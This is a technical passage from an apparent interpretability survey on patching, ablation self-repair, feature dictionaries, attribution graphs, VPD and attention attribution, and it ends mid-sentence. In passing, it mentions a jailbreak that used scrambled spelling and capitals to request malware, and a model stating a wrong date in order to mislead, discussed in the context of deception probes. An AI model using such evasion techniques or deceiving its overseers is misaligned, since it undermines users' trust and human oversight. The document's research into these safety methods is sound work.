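
### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Patching a whole component replaces everything it carries, so researchers often patch a single direction within an activation instead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can produce the expected change in the model's answer through a pathway the model does not normally use.

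Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units take the values $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals $x$. Only the third unit carries the signal to the output, because the first has no connection to it and the second is always zero.

Suppose we patch from an input of 3 into an input of 1, along the direction that points equally towards the first and second units. The two activations differ along this direction because the first unit is 3 in one and 1 in the other. The patch moves the activation from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(2, 1, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$. The network behaves as if its input had been 3, although the patch did not change the unit that carries the signal. The difference in the disconnected unit caused the patch to activate the dormant one.

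This can easily happen in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in a much-studied task. The prompt introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal which of the two names comes first, and later heads that use this signal to copy the right name. MLP layer 8 is between these two groups but seemed to contribute very little.

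They used distributed alignment search to train a direction in that MLP layer so that patching along it would have the largest possible effect. They did the same in the residual stream just after the layer. Then they removed from each direction the part that could not affect the task. For the MLP layer, this was the part that its output matrix cancels, and for the stream, it was the part that the name-copying heads cannot read. The table shows how much patching reduced the gap between the scores for the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name scores higher on average.

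| What they patched | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of the effect, and replacing the whole activation slightly helped the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. The group even found a direction with a stronger effect after giving the MLP layer random weights, so the effect cannot depend on anything the layer had learned.

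Another possible reading is that the MLP layer contains two directions that both matter and normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out, but they think it unlikely. They argue that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components should contain a direction like this, and that it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the task.

The result also helps explain why ROME works at so many layers. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and removing the disconnected part of that intervention eliminates almost all of its effect. An edit can therefore create a new pathway to the answer in a layer that never stored the fact.

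Some researchers recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, because everything passing from earlier to later layers at a token position has to go through it. This is a good technical reason to favour a site that is also convenient. However, neither a successful probe nor a successful patch there shows which component produced the information.

### How other components hide a removal

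Ablation has the opposite weakness, because it can make an important component look unimportant. Researchers measure how much by comparing the component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the answer's score. The total effect is how much the score changes when the component is removed and later components respond. If an attention head adds 0.5 to a score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, other parts of the model have made up 0.3. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

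McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later components can compensate for a removed layer in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They removed whole attention layers while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, later components restored about 70% of the lost score. Some of this came from a later attention layer that increased its contribution. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally hold down the score of the leading answer and did so less after the removal. The model was trained without randomly switching off parts of the network, so that practice, which had been suggested as the reason models learn to compensate, cannot be the whole explanation.

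If the model repairs 70% of the damage from an ablation, a layer that contributes 2 points to an answer appears to contribute 0.6. A layer that contributes 0.6 points without any repair gives the same result, so ablation cannot distinguish the two.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that self-repair also happens when single heads are removed, in several model families and on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, the model did better without the head. They attribute roughly 30% of the repair to layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves every other contribution larger. This part of the repair is a side effect of normalisation and isn't evidence of spare mechanisms.

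Other repair comes from specific components. In GPT-2 small, three heads do most of the copying of the right name on the Mary and John task. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied the effect of removing these heads in *Copy Suppression* (2023). Two later heads that normally reduce the score of a copied name accounted for 39% of the repair, because they had less copying to counteract. Separate backup heads also contributed, by a different mechanism.

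Ablation is still useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a search for a circuit only has to decide whether each component belongs in it. Since a few components usually matter far more than the rest, they may still rank highest even when ablation greatly underestimates their effects. But self-repair strengthens ablation's bias towards concentrated mechanisms, because compensation can cancel out the small effects of a widely spread mechanism.

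### Attention heads that pass three tests and fail a fourth

If each method has its own weakness, combining them seems a natural answer. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested how far that gets for attention heads, using three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke applied four tests:

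- **Necessity:** removing the head damages one kind of task more than the others.
- **Decodability:** a probe can read the task from the head's activation.
- **Repair:** restoring the head's original activation undoes the damage on the same prompt.
- **Transfer:** moving the activation into a different prompt makes the model perform the source prompt's operation.

In the Qwen model, five selected heads seemed to matter mainly for clock-time problems. Removing them divided the probability of the right answer by about 6.5, compared with at most 1.6 for other tasks. Restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Quirke then moved that activation from a problem about adding times to one about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but an activation from another subtraction problem raised it by 1.34.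 The head was therefore carrying something general about the prompt rather than the choice of operation.

None of the heads given the transfer test passed it cleanly. The full test covered about eight of the fifteen combinations of model and task. The method could transfer a known task representation into a Qwen prompt that left the task open, raising the success rate from 27% to 80%, but it failed with the same representation when the prompt explicitly called for the opposite task. Quirke therefore cautions that a negative result might reflect the limits of the method. The portable instruction could also lie in an MLP layer or be spread over several heads. Even so, the positive findings are weaker than they look, because a head can be necessary, readable and repairable without holding the computation a researcher might name it after.

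### Final layers show the answer, not the reasons for it

In Quirke's study, a head in layer 23 of the Qwen model seemed important for arithmetic. Restoring its activation over the prompt repaired only 2% of the damage, because the head mattered while the model was producing the answer, not while it was processing the problem. Further tests showed that the damage was not specific to arithmetic. The head appears to help the model output an answer that other components have computed.

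The final layers are generally difficult to judge because they do well on both readability and effect, regardless of what happened earlier in the network. The unembedding matrix reads only the final vector of the residual stream, so patching that vector always transfers the whole answer, as in the last row of the patching example. The answer is also easy to read there because the model converts that vector into words in the next step.

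The final vector may not contain the reasons for an answer. Suppose a model gives a wrong date because it hasn't learned the right one, and another time gives the same wrong date to mislead. The final vector has to produce the same word in both cases and need not record why. Traces of earlier steps may survive because the residual stream is a sum, and a deception probe could sometimes detect them. But no attention head or MLP layer reads the stream after the last layer, so at that point the model can pass information to later positions only through the word it chooses.

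Late layers still affect the answer, mostly by adjusting scores, as the MLP layers that lower the score of the leading answer do. McGrath and colleagues found that the last layers act almost entirely directly, through their own output, because few components come after them. They also found that early layers have large total effects but almost no direct effects.

### What benchmarks can settle

Researchers can reply that methods for finding mechanisms don't have to be perfect if we can measure which ones work better. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that compares methods on the Mary and John sentences, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Every method has to use the same pairs of prompts, because changing the pairs changes what patching tests for.

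One part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a circuit. The method ranks the connections between components, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on, while patching everything else. If $m$ is the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers, $C_k$ the circuit containing a fraction $k$ of the connections, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component patched, then

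$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{distance} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k) \rvert \, dk$$

A distance of zero means that circuits of every size behave like the full model. The benchmark also includes a small model trained to use a known circuit. For this model, the score is the chance that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it.

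| Method | Distance, GPT-2 small on names | Distance, Qwen 2.5 on names | Score on the known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The two EAP methods use gradients to estimate, all at once, the effect of patching each connection. EAP-IG-inputs did best on average over the whole benchmark. Both methods are far better than chance, so the most sweeping version of the dead-salmon worry doesn't hold for these tasks. Exact patching did surprisingly badly in two of the three columns. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because it used fewer examples, since it is so slow, and because it tested each connection alone, while the benchmark removes many together.

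The other part tests whether a method can find a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition. The sum 17 + 25 has a carry and 30 + 47 does not, so if a researcher has found the carry, patching it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search, which trains a direction for each variable, generally did best. But for the carry, even at its best layer in Llama 3.1, it produced the predicted answer only 65% of the time. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the raw coordinates of the activations.

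A follow-up competition improved several scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that a more flexible version of distributed alignment search raised the average success rate for finding a city's country in Llama 3.1 from 58% to 70%. They warn that a flexible enough method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, so a higher score could mean a worse explanation. They call for more controls to check whether a method has found the variable or learned it.

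Methods also score better on the benchmark when they resemble its own test. The benchmark evaluates circuits by patching from another prompt, so Mueller and colleagues expected circuits found that way to beat circuits found with other kinds of ablation, and they did. Its tasks have short answers that are clearly right or wrong, and its largest model has 8 billion parameters. Researchers can compare a method's result with the actual mechanism only in the small model whose circuit is known. In that model, the method with the best overall record still ranks a false connection above a true one 29% of the time.

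## How much of the computation do dictionaries of features capture?

Researchers now have working methods for MLP layers and the residual stream mainly because of dictionaries of features. But a dictionary only approximates the activations it describes. If it misses a large part of the computation at a site, researchers could study that site at length and still overlook what matters there.

### Four kinds of dictionary

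Every dictionary has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns activations into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into activations. The four kinds of dictionary differ in which activations the encoder takes as input and which the decoder reproduces.

A sparse autoencoder reads an activation $x$ at one site and reproduces the same activation:

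$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column $d_i$ of the decoder matrix is the direction of one feature, and training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

The second term penalizes using many features. It multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its direction, because otherwise halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would lower the penalty.

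The penalty causes some of the reconstruction error. Suppose only one feature is present, with a direction of length 1 and a true strength of 10. Training then minimises $(10 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 10 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 2$, the dictionary gives the feature a strength of 9, and it would drop any feature weaker than 1. Some newer dictionaries use JumpReLU, which sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged, but they still have to drop some features to keep the list short.

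A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output $y$, so the first term of its loss is $\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2$, where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored this design in 2024 as a way to trace circuits through MLP layers. A sparse autoencoder feature typically combines many neurons, so a researcher tracing what produced it has to account for each neuron's nonlinearity. A transcoder feature depends on the layer's input through a single vector, so a researcher can trace it back to that input without analyzing the neurons.

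Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which reads and reproduces several layers at once. With $x^l$ for the activation at layer $l$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}\, x^l + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^l = W^l_{\text{dec}}\, f + b^l_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\text{loss} = \sum_l \lVert x^l - \hat{x}^l \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_l \lVert d^l_i \rVert$$

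Each feature in a crosscoder has one strength but a separate direction in every layer. A crosscoder applied to only one layer is a sparse autoencoder, and one that reads just an MLP layer's input and reproduces just its output is a transcoder.

The cross-layer transcoder combines the last two ideas. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used it to study an 18-layer model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer $k$ and helps to predict the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

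$$f^k = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^k_{\text{enc}}\, x^k), \qquad \hat{y}^l = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W^{k \to l}_{\text{dec}}\, f^k$$

The penalty for each feature is $\lambda \tanh(c\, \lVert d_i \rVert f_i)$, where $d_i$ is all of the feature's output vectors joined end to end. Since tanh levels off at 1, every strongly active feature receives about the same penalty, and the total penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

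### One concept in several layers

Suppose that when a model processes "Rome is in", the residual stream at the last position contains the features "Rome" and "a country comes next" from layer 4 onwards. MLP layers 6 and 7 each use these two features to add part of a third, "Italy". The table gives the strength of each feature after each layer.

| Layer | "Rome" | "A country comes next" | "Italy" |
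|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer, each non-zero entry requires its own feature, for a total of 13. A diagram of how these features influence one another needs 14 arrows. Ten only show a feature persisting into the next layer, and the other four show the first two features producing "Italy" twice. With an ideal crosscoder, the diagram would have three features and two arrows. Lindsey and colleagues use an example with the same structure to motivate crosscoders.

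"Italy" is also a simple case of a feature that two layers build together. When such features share neurons with others, this is called cross-layer superposition. Two successive MLP layers can work almost in parallel, because both read from the residual stream and add to it. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it can easily split one step across two layers. Transcoders trained on each layer separately would then find two weaker "Italy" features, without showing that they are parts of the same feature.

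Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate sparse autoencoders. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which suggests that the layers repeat a lot of structure. At large computing budgets, however, it needed about twice as much computing power as the autoencoders to reach the same loss. Most of its features were strongest at one layer and faded in the layers on either side, often gradually. Several layers building a feature together would produce this pattern, but so would one layer creating a feature and the next amplifying it.

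A later paper, *fmxcoders*, gives a reason to doubt that crosscoders are good at detecting features that several layers build together. Standard crosscoders spread their decoder weights evenly over the layers, which makes features look more distributed than they are. On average, only one or two layers effectively determine whether a feature is active.

### How to make an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues build the attribution graph for a prompt from a cross-layer transcoder in six steps:

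1. Run the model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation factors.
2. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoder's features.
3. At every layer and token position, subtract the reconstructed MLP output from the real one and add the difference back as a constant.
4. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values.
5. Calculate the direct effect of each feature, token embedding and added constant on every later feature and on the output scores.
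6. Remove the nodes and connections that contribute least to the answer.

Holding the recorded values fixed makes every direct effect linear, at the price of leaving the attention patterns unexplained. If $a_s$ is the strength of a source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of all direct routes from it to a target feature, the connection between them has the value $a_s w_{s \to t}$. The target's total input, before its threshold, is the sum of its connections:

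$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The constants from step 3 are the error nodes. Suppose an "Italy" feature has a total input of 10, of which 6 comes from a "Rome" feature, 1 from the embedding of "in" and 3 from an error node at layer 5. The graph accounts for the full 10, but it doesn't show what produced the 3, because error nodes influence later nodes and have no inputs from earlier ones. A researcher who traces an answer back to an error node can't trace it any further.

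Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes this corrected version, called the local replacement model, from a full replacement model that uses only the reconstructed outputs. The correction guarantees that the local version always gives the original model's answer, so their agreement is not evidence that the features are good.

Used alone, the 10 million features in the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model led to the same next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded easy prompts by choosing ones that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

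Another measure is the share of the influence on an answer that can be traced back to the words of the prompt. For one example prompt, this share was 61% with the cross-layer transcoder and 37% with a separate transcoder for each layer. The rest started at error nodes.

The final step loses more. To rank the nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute size of each connection, scale the inputs of every node so that they add up to 1, and put the results in a matrix $A$. Adding up the paths of every length gives the total influence of each node on each other node:

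$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The default setting typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group similar features by hand and publish a simplified diagram of the parts they find most interesting.

### What the features leave out

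In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues reported that their largest dictionaries had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5% for an 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Haiku dictionary had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active on each token.

In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that the error has structure, which makes it matter more than random noise would. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger dictionaries also mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones. The part of the error that a linear function could not predict seemed to contain fewer unlearned features than the rest, so training bigger dictionaries may not remove that part.

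The errors are a bigger problem on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling and capitals to ask Haiku for malware, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. The LessWrong forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* similarly reports that on complex, rare or unfamiliar prompts, error nodes carry a substantial share of the influence. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text, so the average error on ordinary text probably understates the problem for safety work.

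Reconstruction error also doesn't show how much worse a model performs when a dictionary's reconstructions replace its activations. To measure this, many papers report the share of the loss recovered, where loss measures how badly the model predicts text. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 12 if we set a layer's activations to zero and to 3 if we replace them with the dictionary's reconstructions. The dictionary has recovered 90% of the difference, but a far weaker model could also have a loss of 3.

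A more demanding measure is how early in its training the original model had the same loss as the model with the dictionary inserted. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found only one earlier method with a published figure of this kind. In 2024, OpenAI researchers replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then performed as it would have after 10% of its training compute. That figure is now dated, but few newer dictionaries have a comparable one.

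The features also depend on the random starting weights and the size of the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same Llama model and data, but with different starting weights, shared only about 30% of their 131,000 features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. The features became more specific as the dictionary grew, which is called feature splitting. A list of features therefore partly reflects choices the researchers made.

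Inactive features can matter too. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. To explain why Haiku invents facts about someone, a researcher needs to know why those features were inactive, but a graph of active features leaves them out by default.

### When the graph shows the wrong steps

A dictionary can reproduce a model's activations exactly and still misrepresent how the model computed them. Suppose layer 1 turns A into B, and layer 2 turns B into C. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single layer-1 feature that detects A and writes both B and C, because its features can write to all later layers. As long as B always follows from A, the reconstruction is perfect, but the graph shows A leading directly to C instead of through B.

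This solution has a lower sparsity penalty because it uses one active feature instead of two. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model of Boolean logic whose real steps are known. It also gives preliminary evidence that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different explanations of the same behaviour in real language models.

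Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaces them with features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. But only the longer graph can show Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other as they pass through the layers. If the original model does the same, the shorter graph leaves out a real part of the mechanism.

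They checked their graphs by changing features and measuring the effects in the real model. The influence that a graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for choosing experiments than for describing long chains of steps.

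### Splitting weights instead of activations

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has developed an alternative that starts from the weights. A transcoder usually has many more units than the layer it imitates, so it can reach the same outputs by means that the layer could not use. The method of Bushnaq and colleagues, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, avoids this by splitting the model's own weight matrices into pieces:

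$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each piece measures how much of the direction $v_c$ is present in its input and adds that much of $u_c$ to its output. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The pieces should meet four conditions:

- They add up to the original weights. The remainder $\Delta$ guarantees this, and training keeps it small.
- The model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
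- Removing the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output nearly unchanged.
- Each piece is as simple as possible. To encourage this, training penalises pieces that the model needs often.

The third condition prevents VPD from treating pieces as unneeded just because their effects cancel out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the score for "Italy" and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes all supposedly unneeded pieces together could wrongly label both as unneeded. Removing only the second piece raises the score by 5, so VPD has to treat both as needed.

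To apply this condition, a second network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each piece at each token position, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each piece by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, so a piece with an importance of 1 is unchanged and a piece with an importance of 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Trying every combination of these numbers would take too long, so training uses some random combinations and some that an optimiser has adjusted to do as much damage as possible (the adversarial ablation test).

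Without such a test, a method could create a separate piece for each training text, with each piece just producing the right answer for its text. Each piece would work perfectly with all the others removed, but together they would be a lookup table unrelated to the model's own mechanisms. This scheme fails when the test switches the other pieces partly back on, because they interfere.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices into pieces, leaving out the embedding and unembedding. The method used 9,972 of the 38,912 available pieces, with an average of 205 needed per token. The table shows how well the model worked with different sets of pieces. The last column gives the share of the original training compute at which the model reached the same loss.

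| What remains in the model | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Bushnaq and colleagues compare their range of 8% to 27% favourably with the 10% for GPT-4, because they decomposed a whole model rather than one layer. But the 27% comes from runs that keep random amounts of the supposedly unneeded pieces. With only the needed pieces, the range is 8% to 12%. Their four-layer model also has far less to capture than GPT-4. Performance alone therefore doesn't show that VPD leaves out less than earlier methods.

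The decomposition also doesn't fully pass its own test, because some combinations of "unneeded" pieces can ruin the output. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. They don't think complete robustness is the right goal, because a thorough search can exploit small amounts of interference from parts the model isn't using. How much robustness is enough remains an open question.

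The test is still useful for judging circuits. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of pieces that would produce this answer with the others removed, and found a set of six. With only these pieces, the probability rose to 0.895, and the model also predicted "her" after "The lady lost". The six pieces formed two sensible pathways, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other responding to the verb.

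When the adversarial test partly restored the other pieces, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six pieces promoted "her" but did not suppress pathways that favoured other words. A search that included the adversarial test kept 150 pieces, and the probability under that test was 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects much of the earlier work that looks for circuits by removing everything else. A short, readable circuit may produce the right answer while leaving out most of the computation.

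On the same small model, VPD lost less performance than transcoders for a given number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective. This general lead disappeared when the methods shared an objective, although VPD still did better on objectives it had not trained on. Its clearest advantage was on feature splitting. Transcoders found more and more features as their dictionaries grew, but VPD used about the same number of pieces whether it had half or four times the usual number available. VPD can also break down attention layers, which most dictionaries handle poorly.

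To test whether the pieces are useful, the group edited one by hand so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects, and the group had deliberately chosen an easy case. No one has yet shown that VPD works on models anywhere near the size of those that raise safety concerns.

### Do ordinary neurons suffice?

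Researchers developed both dictionaries and VPD in the belief that neurons are poor units of explanation, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. Using neurons requires no extra training and no reconstruction, so there is no reconstruction error.

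Their main test uses Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher score than "has". They ranked the neurons by their effect on the gap between these scores, kept the highest-ranked ones as the circuit and set all the others to their average activations. A good circuit should preserve the gap, and removing the circuit should eliminate it. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

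Two changes made neurons look much better than they had in earlier comparisons. The first was to measure neurons before the MLP layer mixes their contributions together, whereas earlier comparisons had usually measured the layer's output. This gave circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. The second change was to replace the usual ranking method with RelP, which holds attention patterns and other nonlinear steps fixed and needs one backward pass through the model instead of ten.

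With both changes, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results, which matched the features from Llama Scope. Neurons also remained competitive with dictionary features in two Gemma 2 models. For subject–verb agreement, the experiments support the claim that neuron circuits can be as small as feature circuits.

These results are weaker evidence that neurons suffice in general. The task is a choice between two forms of a verb, and the attention layers still run in full. The test also sets all the other neurons to their averages at once. The six-piece circuit for "her" passed a similar test but failed the adversarial one. Removing the 200 neurons eliminates the behaviour, which shows that they matter, but not that the rest are irrelevant in every combination.

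A small set of neurons can also have a complicated structure. When Arora and colleagues selected connections as well as neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the behaviour. Some of the neurons are also hard to interpret. One in layer 19 activates negatively on plural subjects in English, which makes sense for the task, but its positive activations seem to involve Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "to be able to".

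In a second experiment, the group asked an instruction-trained version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They manually excluded 12 neurons that were active on every dataset, and their method then selected 257 others. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups altered the model's top answer in ways that fitted the groups' labels. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of its capital.

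This is good evidence that some individual neurons have an understandable role in a two-step answer. But the researchers chose the clearest 23 by hand, and the 12 they excluded may contribute to the answer without being specific to it.

Ameisen and colleagues, however, had found that both kinds of transcoder did much better than neurons on general text. But they kept only neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold, and Arora and colleagues object that a fair comparison would apply the same tracing method to all the neurons. The two groups also measured different things. A transcoder may be a better summary of everything an MLP layer does, even if neurons give an equally small circuit for one grammatical choice. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

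## What is missed when attention patterns go unexplained?

Most circuits described so far take a model's attention patterns as given, so they can show what information reached a position, but not why the model moved that information rather than something else.

### Why the first graphs froze attention

Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention patterns to keep the direct effects of features on one another linear. This also separates explaining what the model does given its attention patterns from explaining the patterns themselves, a division Elhage and colleagues had made in 2021. The graphs Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025 cover only the first part.

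Ameisen and colleagues found that leaving attention patterns unexplained made their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows a direct connection from "Sally" features at the first "Sally" to the final score for "Sally", but it doesn't explain why the model chose that word over other earlier words, such as "visiting" or "sad". The 2021 work on induction heads had explained this kind of choice, so Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method might seem a regression.

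The mechanism is harder to guess for multiple-choice questions. Haiku answers B when asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces this answer to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)", but it doesn't show the step of interest, which is how the model picked out 1945.

Frozen attention patterns can also make a word look irrelevant. When a model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly changes where heads attend. They say their published case studies focus on prompts where attention was not central, so the examples that made the method well known came from behaviour that it could explain.

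### How to split an attention score into pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, introduced a way to fill the gap, which they call QK attribution. It starts from the score that a head computes before the softmax. With $x_q$ for the vector at the current position (the query side), $x_k$ for the vector at a position the head might attend to (the key side), and the usual scaling left out, the score is

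$$s_{qk} = x_q\, W_{QK}\, x_k^\top$$

This expression is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each vector when the other stays fixed. If both vectors are sums, the score is therefore a sum over pairs. A sparse autoencoder writes $x_q$ as a sum of features with strengths $f_i$ and directions $d_i$, plus a bias $b$ and an error $e_q$. It does the same for $x_k$, with strengths $g_j$. Multiplying out gives

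$$s_{qk} = \sum_i \sum_j f_i\, g_j \left(d_i\, W_{QK}\, d_j^\top\right) + \text{terms that involve a bias or an error}$$

Each term in the double sum measures how much one query feature and one key feature together raise or lower the score. The terms add up to the whole score, so a researcher can rank them by size and read the descriptions of the features in the largest ones.

Suppose a head at the end of a multiple-choice question is deciding between two options. A "correct answer" feature on option B interacts with the query side to add 3 to B's score, and various other pairs add 1 to the score of each option. B then scores 4 and its rival scores 1, so B's share of the attention is

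$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^1} \approx 0.95$$

Without the "correct answer" feature, both options score 1 and each gets 0.5. That feature therefore accounts for the head's entire preference for B.

If 100 features are active at each position, there are 10,000 pairs of features per head for each pair of positions. Reconstruction error also matters more here than elsewhere, because it affects both of the vectors used to compute the attention score. If features account for 80% of what a head reads from each vector, pairs of features account for only 64% of the score.

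### How to find which heads to examine

Explaining an attention score is useful only if the researcher knows which head's score to explain. In a graph made from transcoders, two connected features may be many layers apart, and the number of possible routes through the heads multiplies with each layer between them.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing connections only between neighbouring layers. A connection can then pass through several heads side by side, but not through a chain of them. The contribution of each head, called its head loading, is

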